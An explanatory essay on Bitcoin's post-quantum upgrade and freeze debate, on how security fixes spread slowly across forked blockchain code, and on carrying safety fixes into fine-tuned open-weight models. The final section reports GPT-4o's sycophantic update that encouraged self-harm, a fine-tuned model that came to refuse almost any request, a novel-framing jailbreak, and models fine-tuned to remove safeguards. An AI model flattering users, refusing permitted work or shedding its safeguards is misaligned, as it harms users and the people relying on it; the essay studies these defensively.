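Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers testing unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They also moved up the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

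Neither company mentioned Bitcoin or elliptic curves. Poinsot and colleagues (2026) inferred from the news that confidence in secp256k1 "seems to be eroding", as they wrote on 7 December in *Design for a Bitcoin cryptography upgrade*. Investors had drawn a similar conclusion. According to Roberts, Bitcoin's price had fallen more than 20% in a week, to around $48,000, whereas the chain split in August had barely moved it.

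The design of 7 December, by the nine signers and a tenth developer, adds a new type of output that can contain several alternative ways to spend the coins in it. There are two kinds:

- The first uses SHRINCS, a post-quantum scheme built from hash functions. A wallet can require a second signature as well, on a larger elliptic curve called P-521, in case its SHRINCS code has a bug.
- The second uses P-521 alone, which keeps signatures small and lets wallets go on deriving many addresses from one key as they do today.

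P-521 protects better than secp256k1 against advances in mathematical attacks, but a powerful enough quantum computer would break both. The developers therefore expect a later soft fork to disable the P-521 option if thieves are about to break it, and they tell wallet makers always to include a SHRINCS option so that owners could still reach their coins. They chose a standard curve to make adoption easier for wallet makers, and they preferred P-521 to the smaller P-384 because Bitcoin has never dropped a cryptographic assumption once people relied on it.

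### Coins that never move

A new type of output protects only the coins that owners move into it. The oldest outputs contain the public key itself, and many other owners have revealed theirs by using an address more than once. *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset* (Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 34% of all bitcoin, or nearly 7 million coins, had a visible public key on 1 March 2026. Roberts estimates that about 6 million coins are at issue and assigns them to early owners. Some of the exposed coins belong to active users who can still move them, so fewer are abandoned, but nobody knows how many. An estimated 1.1 million of the exposed coins belong to Bitcoin's unidentified creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. At $48,000 each, those would be worth about $53 billion to a thief.

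The proposal by Lopp and colleagues, BIP-361, would come after a soft fork that adds new signatures, and it has two phases:

1. About three years after BIP-361 activates, nodes would reject payments to old types of address. Owners could still move coins out of them.
2. Two years after that, an old signature would no longer be enough to spend coins. The owner would also have to pass a test that someone with a quantum computer could not.

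Most wallets made since 2012 derive their keys from a single secret seed, and the test relies on this. A thief who calculates a private key from a public key learns only that key, while the owner also knows the seed and could prove it.

The first version of BIP-0361 was harsher because it would have invalidated old signatures and left coin recovery to a possible third phase. In April 2026 a developer known as conduition (2026), in *Corrections to BIP-0361 on rescue protocols*, merged the two phases because adding recovery later would require a hard fork. Once nodes reject every old signature, accepting some of them again would loosen the rules. Lopp accepted the change but worried that the new wording obscured that some old wallets probably have no such recovery method.

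The earliest coins are among the hardest to rescue, because an owner whose public key was always visible may know nothing that a thief could not calculate. For those coins, Lopp and colleagues support "Hourglass", a separate idea that would slow theft without preventing it, by limiting how fast anyone can spend the coins. BIP-361 itself lists throttled theft as a bad option, because the thieves would bid against each other for space in blocks. So the best-known plan for a freeze doesn't fully decide what happens to Satoshi's coins.

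One argument for restricting old coins is that, if they are left alone, anyone who breaks the signatures can take them. Millions of coins would then go to whoever gets there first, who may sell them all or want to wreck the currency. Satoshi once wrote that lost coins make everyone else's worth slightly more, but Lopp and colleagues reply that coins recovered by a thief make everyone else's worth less, which amounts to "a theft from everyone". They add that a fixed date would push exchanges and wallet makers to upgrade, and that if most owners can pass the test, the plan would be "at most mildly confiscatory". *BIP draft* (2025), the page where developers reviewed the first version, contains a related argument that nobody can force users to accept coins that move under a breakable signature.

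Opponents answer that a freeze is confiscation, whatever the motive. Roberts reports that they see it as something a bank or a government would do. *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* (Prior, 2026) reported on 7 December that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is one of the largest holders of bitcoin, rejects a freeze. EconoTimes' *AnchorWatch CEO Opposes Freezing Satoshi-Linked Bitcoin During Quantum Upgrade Debate* reports that Rob Hamilton, who runs the custody company AnchorWatch, also opposes one and wants Satoshi's coins to stay where they are.

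Supporters of the DAO rescue had an easier case than supporters of a freeze in two respects. They knew who had lost money and could return it, whereas a freeze would return nothing, and nobody can tell whether an owner is dead or just waiting. The people deciding on a freeze would also profit from it, because every other holder would gain a little from the smaller supply. But the DAO's rescuers took ether from an account whose holder had broken none of Ethereum's rules. A freeze would stop a theft before it happened, and an owner who acted within five years would lose nothing.

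Those five years may be too long. Lopp and colleagues cite forecasts of a capable quantum computer between 2027 and 2030. Even if BIP-361 activated at the start of 2027, before the drafts of the new signatures are due, the second phase would begin in about 2032. In April a commenter on conduition's change suggested bringing the first deadline forward if someone demonstrates a sufficiently advanced quantum computer. A mathematical attack run on ordinary computers might come without such a warning.

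A freeze would also treat dissenters differently from Ethereum's 2016 hard fork, which left nodes that weren't updated on the unaltered chain. BIP-361 would be a soft fork, so old software would accept blocks from miners who enforced it. If those miners had most of the hash rate, people who didn't update their nodes would end up on the chain with the frozen coins. To leave, opponents would have to write a rule that rejected that chain and start another.

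### Changing the code and changing who owns what

Poinsot and colleagues proposed a safe place for people to put their coins, and deliberately kept this separate from the question of freezing or burning vulnerable coins, on which they took no position as a group. The new signatures don't take anyone's coins, and a holder who distrusts them can leave coins where they are. Several other developers had arrived at similar designs, and the questions Poinsot and colleagues answered on 7 December were technical, such as which curve to use. By then, people were already objecting to the freeze on principle. This is early evidence, since nobody has yet asked miners and exchanges to adopt either change.

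The DAO's flaw was in its own contract, not in Ethereum, so the 2016 hard fork changed only balances. It led to a lasting split. By contrast, the investor Fred Wilson recalled in AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016) that when Bitcoin split by accident in 2013, people dealt with it quickly and confidence returned. In that case, nobody had tried to take anyone's coins or had a reason to defend the bug.

BIP-110 split the ledger even though it exempted existing coins. Most miners and businesses did not believe that stored data was a flaw that needed a new rule. A fix therefore seems to avoid a split only if people agree that something is broken and the repair leaves their holdings alone.

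The P-521 option in the new design is meant to meet the second condition in advance. The proposal calls for a rule named Tripwire, which would switch the option off automatically if someone who could break the curve chose to prove it. A thief would have no reason to do so, and the proposal acknowledges that Tripwire is not a security mechanism. It is meant to warn everyone who uses P-521, before they put coins there, that the option may close and that they also need a SHRINCS key. A later shutdown would then take nothing from an owner who had followed the rules. Satoshi and the other early owners had no such warning when they received their coins.

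## How security patches travel between forked codebases

Most repairs, such as a fix for a bug that crashes nodes, do not divide a community. But a fix to Bitcoin's software protects only the people who run that software. Hundreds of other coins run modified copies of the code, and each coin's developers have to notice the fix and add it themselves. In the documented cases this took anywhere from one minute to several years, and some developers never added the fix. Developers will have to add post-quantum signatures in the same way.

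### How a flaw gets into a fork

*BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) traced 110 unpatched flaws in forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum to their origins. In 41 cases the fork's developers had copied the flaw with the rest of the code when they created the fork. In 25 they had copied it later, while updating from the original project. The other 44 came from several changes that caused a flaw only in combination.

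A project that forked before a flaw existed can still pick it up in a later update. CVE-2021-3401 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of security flaws) let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through Bitcoin's desktop wallet. Dash, Ravencoin and Bitcoin Gold had the flaw from the start, whereas Dogecoin and DigiByte copied it in during an update.

Programmers keep this code in Git, which records each change as a commit. A fork's developers can copy a single commit from the original, but someone has to read the original's changes and recognise the fix that matters. They can also rebase, which means taking a newer version of the original and reapplying all their own changes on top. Rebasing brings in every fix at once, but it is a lot of work for a fork that has changed much. Copying also gets harder as the code diverges. Bitcoin SV's developers had kept such an old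 version of one piece of code that Bitcoin's patch no longer fitted it.

### The duplicate-input bug

The best-documented case is CVE-2018-17144. A Bitcoin payment lists the coins it spends, called inputs, and nodes must reject a payment that lists the same input twice. Bitcoin Core 0.14 skipped one check for duplicates when a new block arrived, which saved 600 microseconds per block, according to Brave New Coin's *Crisis averted threatening bitcoin bug removed from client*. A later step still detected duplicates, but only with an assertion, a safety check that stops the whole program when something supposedly impossible happens. A miner could therefore crash other people's nodes by putting a payment with a duplicate input in a block.

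Version 0.15 made the bug worse. Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) explains that developers had redesigned how nodes track unspent coins, and the assertion now checked only that a coin had an entry, not that it was unspent. If the coin came from another payment in the same block, the node still crashed. If it came from an earlier block, the entry was still there and the node accepted the payment. A miner with one bitcoin from an earlier block could have listed it twice and sent two bitcoins to a new address, creating one from nothing.

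On 17 September 2018, at 14:57 UTC, an anonymous person reported the crash to several Core developers and to developers of Bitcoin ABC and Bitcoin Unlimited, two programs associated with Bitcoin Cash. Less than three hours later Matt Corallo, a Core developer, realised that a miner could also use the bug to create coins. The Core developers decided to disclose only the crash. They published the fix that evening with a test that demonstrated the crash, released version 0.16.3 the next day and urged everyone to upgrade.

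The fix changed one word in the node's code, from "false" to "true", and it fixed both the crash bug and the inflation bug. Anyone who upgraded for fear of a crash was also protected from inflation. Greg Maxwell had timestamped the hash of a test that created coins, so the developers could later show that they had known about the inflation bug since the first day.

The full problem stayed secret for three days. On 20 September someone described it on a public forum, and another person, David Jaenson, independently reported it to Core. Core then published the full details. By then its developers believed that more than half of the hash rate had upgraded.

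Nobody exploited the bug on Bitcoin's main chain, but someone did on testnet, a practice network with worthless coins. According to Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144*, testnet nodes still running versions 0.15.0 to 0.16.2 accepted the double payment. When a valid chain overtook theirs, they could not undo the payment to switch chains, so they stayed stuck until their operators repaired them by hand.

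### Which forks stayed vulnerable

Core's timeline shows that Bitcoin ABC's developers were alerted at 21:08 that a patch would appear by 22:00. It appeared at 21:57, and Bitcoin ABC published its own a minute later. According to Bitcoin ABC's *Incident report* (2018), its developers deliberately described the change vaguely and gave the new release to mining pools before announcing it. They knew only about the crash at the time. Core's timeline doesn't record anyone telling them that the bug could also create coins.

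Most other projects had to find out about the flaws for themselves. To see which had done so, Hum, Tan and colleagues (*CoinWatch*, 2020) collected the code of 1,094 coins written in C++, the language of Bitcoin Core. For each flaw, they found the commits that had introduced and fixed it in Bitcoin, then marked the faulty lines by hand. They used the dates to rule out coins that were unlikely to contain the flaw, and searched the rest for an exact copy of the lines.

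In October 2018, a month after the fix, 31 coins still contained the duplicate-input bug. Hum and colleagues alerted their developers, and the number fell to nine by February 2019 and four by June 2020. Their paper gives dates for 17 coins:

| When the coin's developers fixed it | Months after Bitcoin's fix | Coins |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 0 | Litecoin, DigiByte, United Bitcoin |
| October 2018 | 1 | Chaincoin, Lynx, Machinecoin, MatrixCoin, Methuselah |
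| November 2018 | 2 | Argentum, CreativeCoin, EliCoin, Unitus |
| April 2019 | 7 | MinexCoin |
| February 2020 | 17 | PlatinCoin |
| Not by the time of the study | – | Irlecoin, MktCoin, Quasarcoin |

The paper counts from the date the bug entered each coin, so Litecoin was vulnerable for 21 months. But Bitcoin had the bug for about as long, and for nearly all of that time the bug was not public. The months after the fix were more dangerous, because anyone could read the fix and look for coins without it.

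The one-word change probably took 17 months to reach the coin because nobody was watching Bitcoin's repository on the coin's behalf. Difficulty can't explain the delay, because copying one word is easy, far easier than copying a change to a model's weights.

On 26 September, six days after the full disclosure, an attacker used the bug to create 235 million pigeoncoins, worth about $15,000, on Pigeoncoin, which had not yet patched it (CoinDesk's *'Bitcoin Bug' Exploited on Crypto Fork as Attacker Prints 235 Million Pigeoncoins* reports the developers' confirmation). Pigeoncoin's developers added the fix the next day. The 31 vulnerable coins were together worth about $35.6 million in early October, so the coins that were slow to patch were mostly small.

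Hum and colleagues report 786 flaws in 384 projects, across four CVEs. Two flaws in Bitcoin's old alert system, each confirmed in 377 coins, account for 754 of them. The duplicate-input bug adds 31, and a flaw from Zcash adds one. About 90% of their tool's warnings were correct, but it can find only exact copies of vulnerable code. In Bitcoin Diamond, they found an edited copy of the function containing the duplicate-input bug that the tool could not detect, so the count of 31 for that bug may be too low.

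### Dating a fix after a rebase

A fork's Git history often doesn't show when a fix arrived. Each commit contains the hash of the one before it, as each block in a blockchain does, so when developers rebase, Git replaces all the fork's own commits with new ones that carry the current date.

Suppose Bitcoin's developers fixed a flaw in March 2015, and a fork's developers rebased in September 2015 and again in June 2018. The fork's history shows the fix with Bitcoin's date, March 2015, followed by the fork's own changes, all dated June 2018. It doesn't show that the fork got the fix in September 2015.

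*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2022) recovers the missing dates from GitHub, which hosts these projects. GitHub keeps information about commits that a rebase has replaced, and a public archive lists events on its projects since 2011. For each patch, the paper's tool, GitWatch, finds the fork's earliest commit built on top of the patch, the earliest GitHub event that includes such a commit, and the earliest tagged release. It reports the shortest of the three delays.

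That choice makes the forks look faster at patching than they are. In one of five cases the researchers checked by hand, a change reached a Dogecoin release after 958 days, but the GitHub events suggested 147. GitWatch can also overestimate the delay if a fork's developers write their own patch and rebase only later.

Andreina and colleagues applied the tool to 47 Bitcoin patches and five coins. The table shows the delay in days for three patches against an attack that could have stopped nodes from receiving blocks:

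| Coin | Patch of 8 February 2014 | Patch of 23 November 2015 | Patch of 29 November 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogecoin | 106 | 90 | 84 |
| Litecoin | 235 | 333 | 326 |
| Dash | 291 | 75 | 69 |
| DigiByte | 1,089 | 437 | 431 |
| Monacoin | 1,092 | 440 | 433 |

Adding the delays to the patch dates shows that DigiByte received its three fixes on 1 or 2 February 2017 and Monacoin received its three on 4 or 5 February, evidently through a single rebase in each case. When a fork patches this way, the delay depends on when it next rebases, not on how serious the flaw is. The patch from 2014 took almost three years to arrive. Of the five coins, only Litecoin consistently added patches within a year.

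### Delays across Bitcoin and Ethereum forks

Yi and colleagues built BlockScope, a tool that finds edited copies of vulnerable code as well as exact ones. It searches a fork for code that resembles the lines around a patch. It then scores how closely the fork's version matches the original code and the patched code, allowing for renaming and for inserted or moved lines. If the original is the better match, BlockScope reports the flaw as unpatched.

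A study of BlockScope, a tool that detects unpatched flaws in forked blockchain code, tested 32 Bitcoin patches on 11 forks of Bitcoin and six Ethereum patches on five forks of Ethereum. BlockScope reported 110 flaws, of which 101 were real, and missed nine other real ones, so its precision and recall were both 91.8%. ReDeBug, an older tool, found 57 of the 110 real flaws. Dogecoin lacked 16 of the 32 Bitcoin fixes and Ravencoin lacked 15, while Bitcoin Cash lacked one and Qtum lacked none.

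The researchers also measured the delay between the original commit and the fork's release for 138 fixes that forks had already made. Bitcoin's own developers released 80% of the patches within 200 days. Among the six Bitcoin forks with enough data, only DigiByte kept up with that schedule, and Qtum came second. The other four released fewer than 20% of their fixes within 200 days, and a few fixes in Bitcoin Cash and Dash took more than 1,000 days. Ethereum's forks released half of their fixes in around 100 days and more than 80% within 200.

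These figures leave out the worst cases, in which a fix never arrived. Dogecoin, Bitcoin SV, Zcash, Horizen and Ravencoin had made so few fixes that Yi and colleagues could not measure their speed. The gap between Bitcoin and Ethereum forks may partly reflect the choice of patches. All six Ethereum patches had CVE numbers, but only four of the 32 Bitcoin patches did, and the researchers found that developers were more willing to fix a flaw that had one.

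DigiByte shows that rebasing keeps a fork up to date with security fixes only while its developers keep doing it. Hum and colleagues found that 90.9% of its code matched Bitcoin 0.17.0, the newest version they compared, so its developers had recently taken in Bitcoin's fixes along with its other changes. But in September 2021, Yi and colleagues found that DigiByte lacked 11 of the 32 fixes, including two from 2019, after version 0.17.0 came out. Its developers had probably not rebased for some time, and they did not answer any of the 11 reports.

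Optimism did worst among the Ethereum forks. In June 2022 it lacked four of the six fixes, and its developers did not answer the reports. Optimism is a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and sends a compact record of them to Ethereum. Polygon, which Yi and colleagues also count as layer-2, had released all six fixes within 110 days, so a network's closeness to Ethereum did not predict how quickly its developers patched. These results are four years old, and Ethereum's developers keep producing fixes for others to copy. In February 2026, Nixpkgs Security Tracker's *Go Ethereum affected by DoS via malicious p2p message* (2026) listed a flaw that let anyone crash a Geth node with one crafted message.

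### Other software, and the people who run it

Slow patching is common outside cryptocurrency too. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) used an archive of public code to trace known flaws from 7,162 projects into 2.2 million forks. Of these forks, 1.7 million appeared to lack at least one fix in their newest version. Most were little-used copies, and only 1,364 passed a modest test of popularity. The researchers narrowed the list to 195 serious cases, read the code, and found that 135 were real. They received 13 replies from maintainers, nine of which confirmed the flaw. Sony's community kernel developers fixed theirs within days, but most of the replies came from maintainers who lacked the resources to keep up.

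Even well-run forks take weeks or months to adopt security patches. Developers of Neovim, a fork of the text editor Vim, took a median of 37 days to port them, and more than a quarter of the patches took over three months (*Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*, 2024). Fixes to the Linux kernel took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, with most of the delay between Android's shared kernel and the phones (*Aftershock*, 2026). Language-model tools can now rewrite a patch to fit a fork's code, and *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares several. These tools could save an active team time, but someone still has to run them and release the result.

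Once a release exists, operators still have to install it. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of Geth nodes were two or more releases behind, and an estimate that about 40% of Parity nodes were still vulnerable a month after a security advisory. Zcash avoids outdated nodes by making old releases expire at each network upgrade. Sources disagree about how many full nodes updated to fix the duplicate-input bug. Bitcoin Optech says an overwhelming majority did, while Hum and colleagues cite a count of only 31.65% after a year.

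### Whom to tell, and when

Publishing a fix shows attackers where to look in every fork that has not copied it, as happened with Pigeoncoin. Andreina and colleagues therefore want developers to tell all forked chains about a flaw before making it public. But each additional team they tell could leak the flaw or use it to attack a competitor. There are also too many teams to reach quickly. The directory Chainlist listed more than 1,400 chains in Ethereum's wider ecosystem by January 2025, according to *Unveiling Ethereum's P2P Network* (2025).

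Developers argued about this in the public thread where Corallo had posted the one-word change, *Fix crash bug with duplicate inputs within a transaction* (TheBlueMatt, 2018). When another developer asked how Core had warned other projects, Corallo answered that the person who found the bug had told some of them at the same time as Core. He said Core had tried to coordinate a release but didn't want to wait much past the end of the business day on the US east coast. Andrea Suisani of Bitcoin Unlimited, who had also received the report, replied that he knew of no such effort and that the list of people told was far from complete. Within a week, ten other developers had linked the fix to their own commits, and someone had opened a discussion asking whether Litecoin was affected.

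Developers often fix a flaw quietly and explain it later. Core's developers did this with CVE-2017-18350, which could let a malicious proxy server take over a user's machine. They merged the patch in September 2017 and disclosed the flaw in June 2019, 21 months later. Dogecoin, DigiByte, Monacoin and Litecoin had added the patch within 151 days, well before outsiders were likely to know why it mattered. Dash's developers didn't add it until November 2019, so Dash users ran software with a publicly known flaw for five months.

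When developers fix a bug silently, people may not install the update because they don't know it matters. In November 2020 Ethereum split into two chains after part of the network had not installed a Geth update that fixed a consensus error. James Prestwich, the founder of Summa, thought Geth's developers should have warned users, ForkLog reported. The next day the Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020) openly described a different bug and warned that it probably affected all forks of Geth.

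That month the Geth team also adopted a disclosure schedule, partly to help downstream projects. Four to eight weeks after releasing a silent fix, the team announces that the release contained one, and it publishes the details four to eight weeks later. The details therefore come out 56 to 112 days after the release. Yi and colleagues found that Ethereum's forks had released only about half of their fixes after 100 days, so the schedule would leave many of them vulnerable when the details came out and suits people who run Geth better than people who maintain forks of it.

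Fixed disclosure deadlines cause trouble even within one currency. *Non-disclosure of a consensus bug in btcd* (2024) records an October 2024 argument among Bitcoin developers about a 90-day deadline for a flaw in btcd, another program for running a Bitcoin node. The patch had taken about three months, which left users almost no time to install it before the deadline. One participant pointed out that Bitcoin Core now has a disclosure policy.

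Rival communities have treated each other better than their public arguments would suggest. Awemany, a developer of Bitcoin Cash and Bitcoin Unlimited, could have used the duplicate-input bug to attack Bitcoin or sold the information, but reported it instead. CryptoGlobe's *The Tale of Bitcoin Core Developer* (2018) describes how Cory Fields, who worked on Core, had found a bug a few months earlier that could have split Bitcoin Cash's chain. He reported it in April 2018, Bitcoin Cash's developers fixed it in May, and he said nothing publicly until August.

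Work on a fork can also protect the original. In 2021 Guido Vranken found a flaw in Geth while auditing Telos EVM, a separate network, and reported it to the Ethereum Foundation. According to Ecosyste.ms, Geth's developers released a patch, and someone then exploited the flaw on Ethereum's main chain, where a minority of nodes split off.

The developers behaved well but still quarrelled over credit. Maxwell (2018), in *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144*, insisted that awemany's report had ruled out the creation of coins. Suisani, writing as sickpig (2018), replied under the same title that awemany had known the bug could create coins and had left this out of the email. If Suisani was right, awemany and the Core developers had each hidden the bug's more dangerous effect from the other.

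## How safety fixes reach, or miss, derived models

The one-word fix for Bitcoin's duplicate-input bug worked in any fork whose developers copied it, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot publish a fix like that. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever a user presents the request as a scene from a novel. No single weight causes this, so the developer trains the model further until it refuses more reliably, then publishes a new file in which most of the weights have changed slightly.

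When a developer releases a better version of a model, copies that others have already fine-tuned do not change, and nobody has to switch. A Bitcoin node without a consensus fix can crash or end up on the wrong chain, which gives its operator a reason to update, but an unrepaired model keeps working as it did before.

Makers of derived models also have less reason to want a fix than makers of derived coins. When an attacker created pigeoncoins from nothing, the loss fell on people who held the coin. When a model helps a user hurt someone, the loss usually falls on a stranger, and some users regard refusals as the defect. People also remove safeguards on purpose. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

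### Models that stay on the company's computers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main chat model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, and the change reached everyone who used the service. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. OpenAI could publish a replacement, but it could not take back the copies people had already downloaded.

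A company can also fix derived models if it keeps their weights. OpenAI, Amazon and others sell fine-tuning as a service, in which a customer uploads training data and uses the resulting model through an API without receiving the weights. The company can therefore add a repair to every customer's model. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation, and its tests are some of the best evidence on how well a repair works after being transferred from one model to another.

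### Adding the repair to the fine-tuned weights

When a developer publishes a repaired base, the maker of a fine-tune can start from it and repeat the training. This is the cleanest solution, but it takes the original training data and the computing power to use it. A cheaper method treats the repair as something to add. Call the original base θ_base, the repaired base θ_fixed and the fine-tuned model θ_ft. Each is a long list of numbers in the same order, so a program can subtract and add them position by position:

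θ_new = θ_ft + (θ_fixed − θ_base)

The part in brackets is what the developer changed. If Δ is what the fine-tuner changed, then θ_ft = θ_base + Δ, and the formula becomes

θ_new = θ_base + Δ + θ_fixed − θ_base = θ_fixed + Δ

The patched model is therefore the repaired base plus the fine-tuner's own changes. Such methods rely on an idea Li and colleagues describe, that adding two sets of changes made to the same base can give a model the abilities from both. Researchers have often seen this work, but nothing guarantees it for a particular pair of changes.

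A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows when a safety fix to a base model also works in models derived from it. The model scores each request as a × danger − b and refuses if the score is above zero. In the original base, a is 1 and b is 5. The developer's patch adds 1 to a and leaves b unchanged. Before the patch, two people had fine-tuned the original on examples that contained nothing worth refusing, which raised b to 5.5 in one model and to 9 in the other. A harmful request has a danger of 4, and a harmless but sensitive question, such as which cleaning products not to mix, has a danger of 2.

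| Version | a | b | Harmful request | Harmless question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 1 | 5 | −1, answers | −3, answers |
| Repaired base | 2 | 5 | 3, refuses | −1, answers |
| Lightly tuned model | 1 | 5.5 | −1.5, answers | −3.5, answers |
| Lightly tuned, patch added once | 2 | 5.5 | 2.5, refuses | −1.5, answers |
| Lightly tuned, patch added twice | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5, refuses | 0.5, refuses |
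| Heavily tuned model | 1 | 9 | −5, answers | −7, answers |
| Heavily tuned, patch added once | 2 | 9 | −1, answers | −5, answers |
| Heavily tuned, patch added twice | 3 | 9 | 3, refuses | −3, answers |

Adding the patch once repairs the lightly tuned model but not the heavily tuned one. Adding it twice repairs the heavily tuned model but makes the lightly tuned one refuse a harmless question. People who use this method on real models multiply the patch by a strength, λ, and a single λ may not work for every descendant.

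Patching a merged model requires knowing its parents and the proportions in which they were combined. If a merge averages two models and only one descends from the flawed base, the merge should receive half the difference between the repaired and flawed base weights, which may be too little to change its behaviour. If both descend from the flawed base, it needs the whole difference.

Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, can erase a safety fix. If a quantized file stores weights to the nearest 0.1, a patch that changes a weight from 0.30 to 0.33 is lost when the weight is rounded again. It is safer to patch the full-precision model and then quantize it, but some makers publish only the quantized file. Even when the full-precision model is patched first, rounding can still undo part of the fix, as may have happened with R1 1776.

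The formula does not work if the weights no longer line up. A pruned model may have smaller matrices than its parent, and a distilled model may have none of its teacher's weights.

Derived models with little training of their own are the easiest to repair. Someone who quantized the original base can do the same to the repaired one. An adapter stays separate from its parent, so a user can load it on the repaired base, which gives θ_fixed + Δ. Swapping the base under an adapter is the closest that models come to updating a shared software library. Most of the direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1 were quantized copies, so a fix from IBM could reach them without any training if someone redid each conversion.

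The difference between two versions of a model includes everything the developer changed, not just the safety fix. DeepSeek's revised model R1-0528 answered questions about China differently from its predecessors. If Perplexity had added the difference between R1-0528 and R1 to its R1 1776 model, it could have imported DeepSeek's new positions on China along with any safety improvement. A developer who wants others to apply a fix to derived models would therefore have to publish one that changes little else.

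### What ordinary fine-tuning does to safety

A derived model may need repair even if its base doesn't, because fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral on maths problems, sentiment labels and code. This material was harmless, but afterwards the models complied with more harmful requests. The effect was stronger when the training data included harmful examples. The paper treats the loss as forgetting, in which a model that learns something new loses part of what it learned before.

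The researchers in that experiment did the fine-tuning themselves, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined models that other people had published. In January 2026 they picked the four text models of one to two billion parameters with the most fine-tunes on Hugging Face. They then searched the hub's tags for fine-tunes and adapters of those four and found 2,688 derived models.

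They kept the 1,298 models whose cards contained words about fine-tuning or safety, then had a language model read the cards. It classified 1,060 cards as stating the training method, 362 as naming the dataset, and only 147 as mentioning any safety measure or intention. They hand-picked a varied group from the models with the best-documented cards and tested two families, with nine models around Llama-3.2-1B and five around Qwen3-1.7B. Each family includes, as a reference, the developer's official version, which is trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

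The tests used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts. Han and Takahashi combined the results into four scores from 0 to 100, and higher is always better:

- Safety measures how well a model resists harmful requests and attempts to trick it.
- Cyber measures how well it resists requests for help with hacking.
- Harmless requests measures how often it answers questions that it has no reason to refuse.
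- General ability measures knowledge and reasoning.

On average, the eight other Llama models scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the official one. But one of the eight, Llama-3.2-1B before Meta trained it to follow instructions, is the official model's parent rather than a fine-tune of it. It scored 17.5 points lower, and without it the average gap is 3.1 points. Much of the remaining gap comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, which scored 14.2 points lower even though its maker had trained it on a content safety dataset. The other six ranged from 5.7 points below the official model to 6.2 points above it.

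A Llama model whose maker had deliberately weakened its refusals lost only 1.9 points on the safety score. Either the maker had little success or the score doesn't measure some of what matters. In both cases, a difference of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is safer.

On average, the four derived Qwen models were slightly safer than the official one, by 0.7 points, but they scored 20.1 points lower on harmless requests. One of them, trained to use software tools, gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on harmless requests, so it had apparently become more likely to refuse almost any request.

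Eight of the eleven fine-tunes in the two families lost some safety, which supports the laboratory result. But the losses were uneven, and model cards did not predict them. The researchers also chose these models for their documentation, so poorly documented models may have lost more or less.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi wanted a repair that needs no training and works on every model in a family. They build it from the official model alone, by recording the model's internal state at the end of harmful and harmless prompts and subtracting the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. The resulting direction roughly separates what the model treats as harmful from everything else. The patch amplifies the part of each layer's output that lies along this direction, by 20% at the default setting for small models.

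Like the weight difference, the patch is added to the weights, but it is far smaller. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, the full difference has 16 million numbers and the patch has 8,000. Users can load and remove the patch like any other adapter. Computing the direction for a small model takes a minute or two on one graphics chip, and the same file then works for every derived model in the family.

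| Score | Official model | Derived models | Derived models with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B: safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B: cyber | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B: harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B: general ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: safety | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: cyber | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: harmless requests | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
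| Qwen3-1.7B: general ability | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

In the Llama family, the patch more than restored the lost safety but lowered the score on harmless requests by 2.1 points. In the Qwen family, fine-tuning had reduced willingness to answer harmless questions but not safety. The patch raised safety without restoring that willingness. Averaged over all four scores, the patch closed about 55% of the gap to the official model for Llama and 36% for Qwen.

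The small models in the table are a poor test of whether the patch reduces general ability. They show no apparent loss, but the official Llama model scored only 16.9 on general ability, so its descendants' scores had little room to fall. Han and Takahashi also tried the patch on four derivatives each of two more capable models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. For the Qwen models, safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5, so the average of the four scores dropped slightly. For the Llama models, safety rose by only 1.3 points and the score for harmless requests fell by 4.4.

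The family averages also don't show that three of the eight small Llama models and four of the eight larger models scored lower overall with the patch than without it. One of these was a coding model that its maker had pruned, so some of its matrices had a different shape from the patch and the repair applied only in part.

The choice of prompts strongly affects the result. The researchers compared six ways of computing the direction. The most forceful one raised the Qwen family's cyber score by 26.8 points, but cut its score for harmless requests by 21.8 and its general ability by 12.8. In another test, they changed only the harmless prompts, replacing benchmark questions with ordinary instructions. One model that the patch had harmed then gained 0.5 points overall instead of losing 1.8. They tried this on only two models, both chosen because the patch had worked poorly on them.

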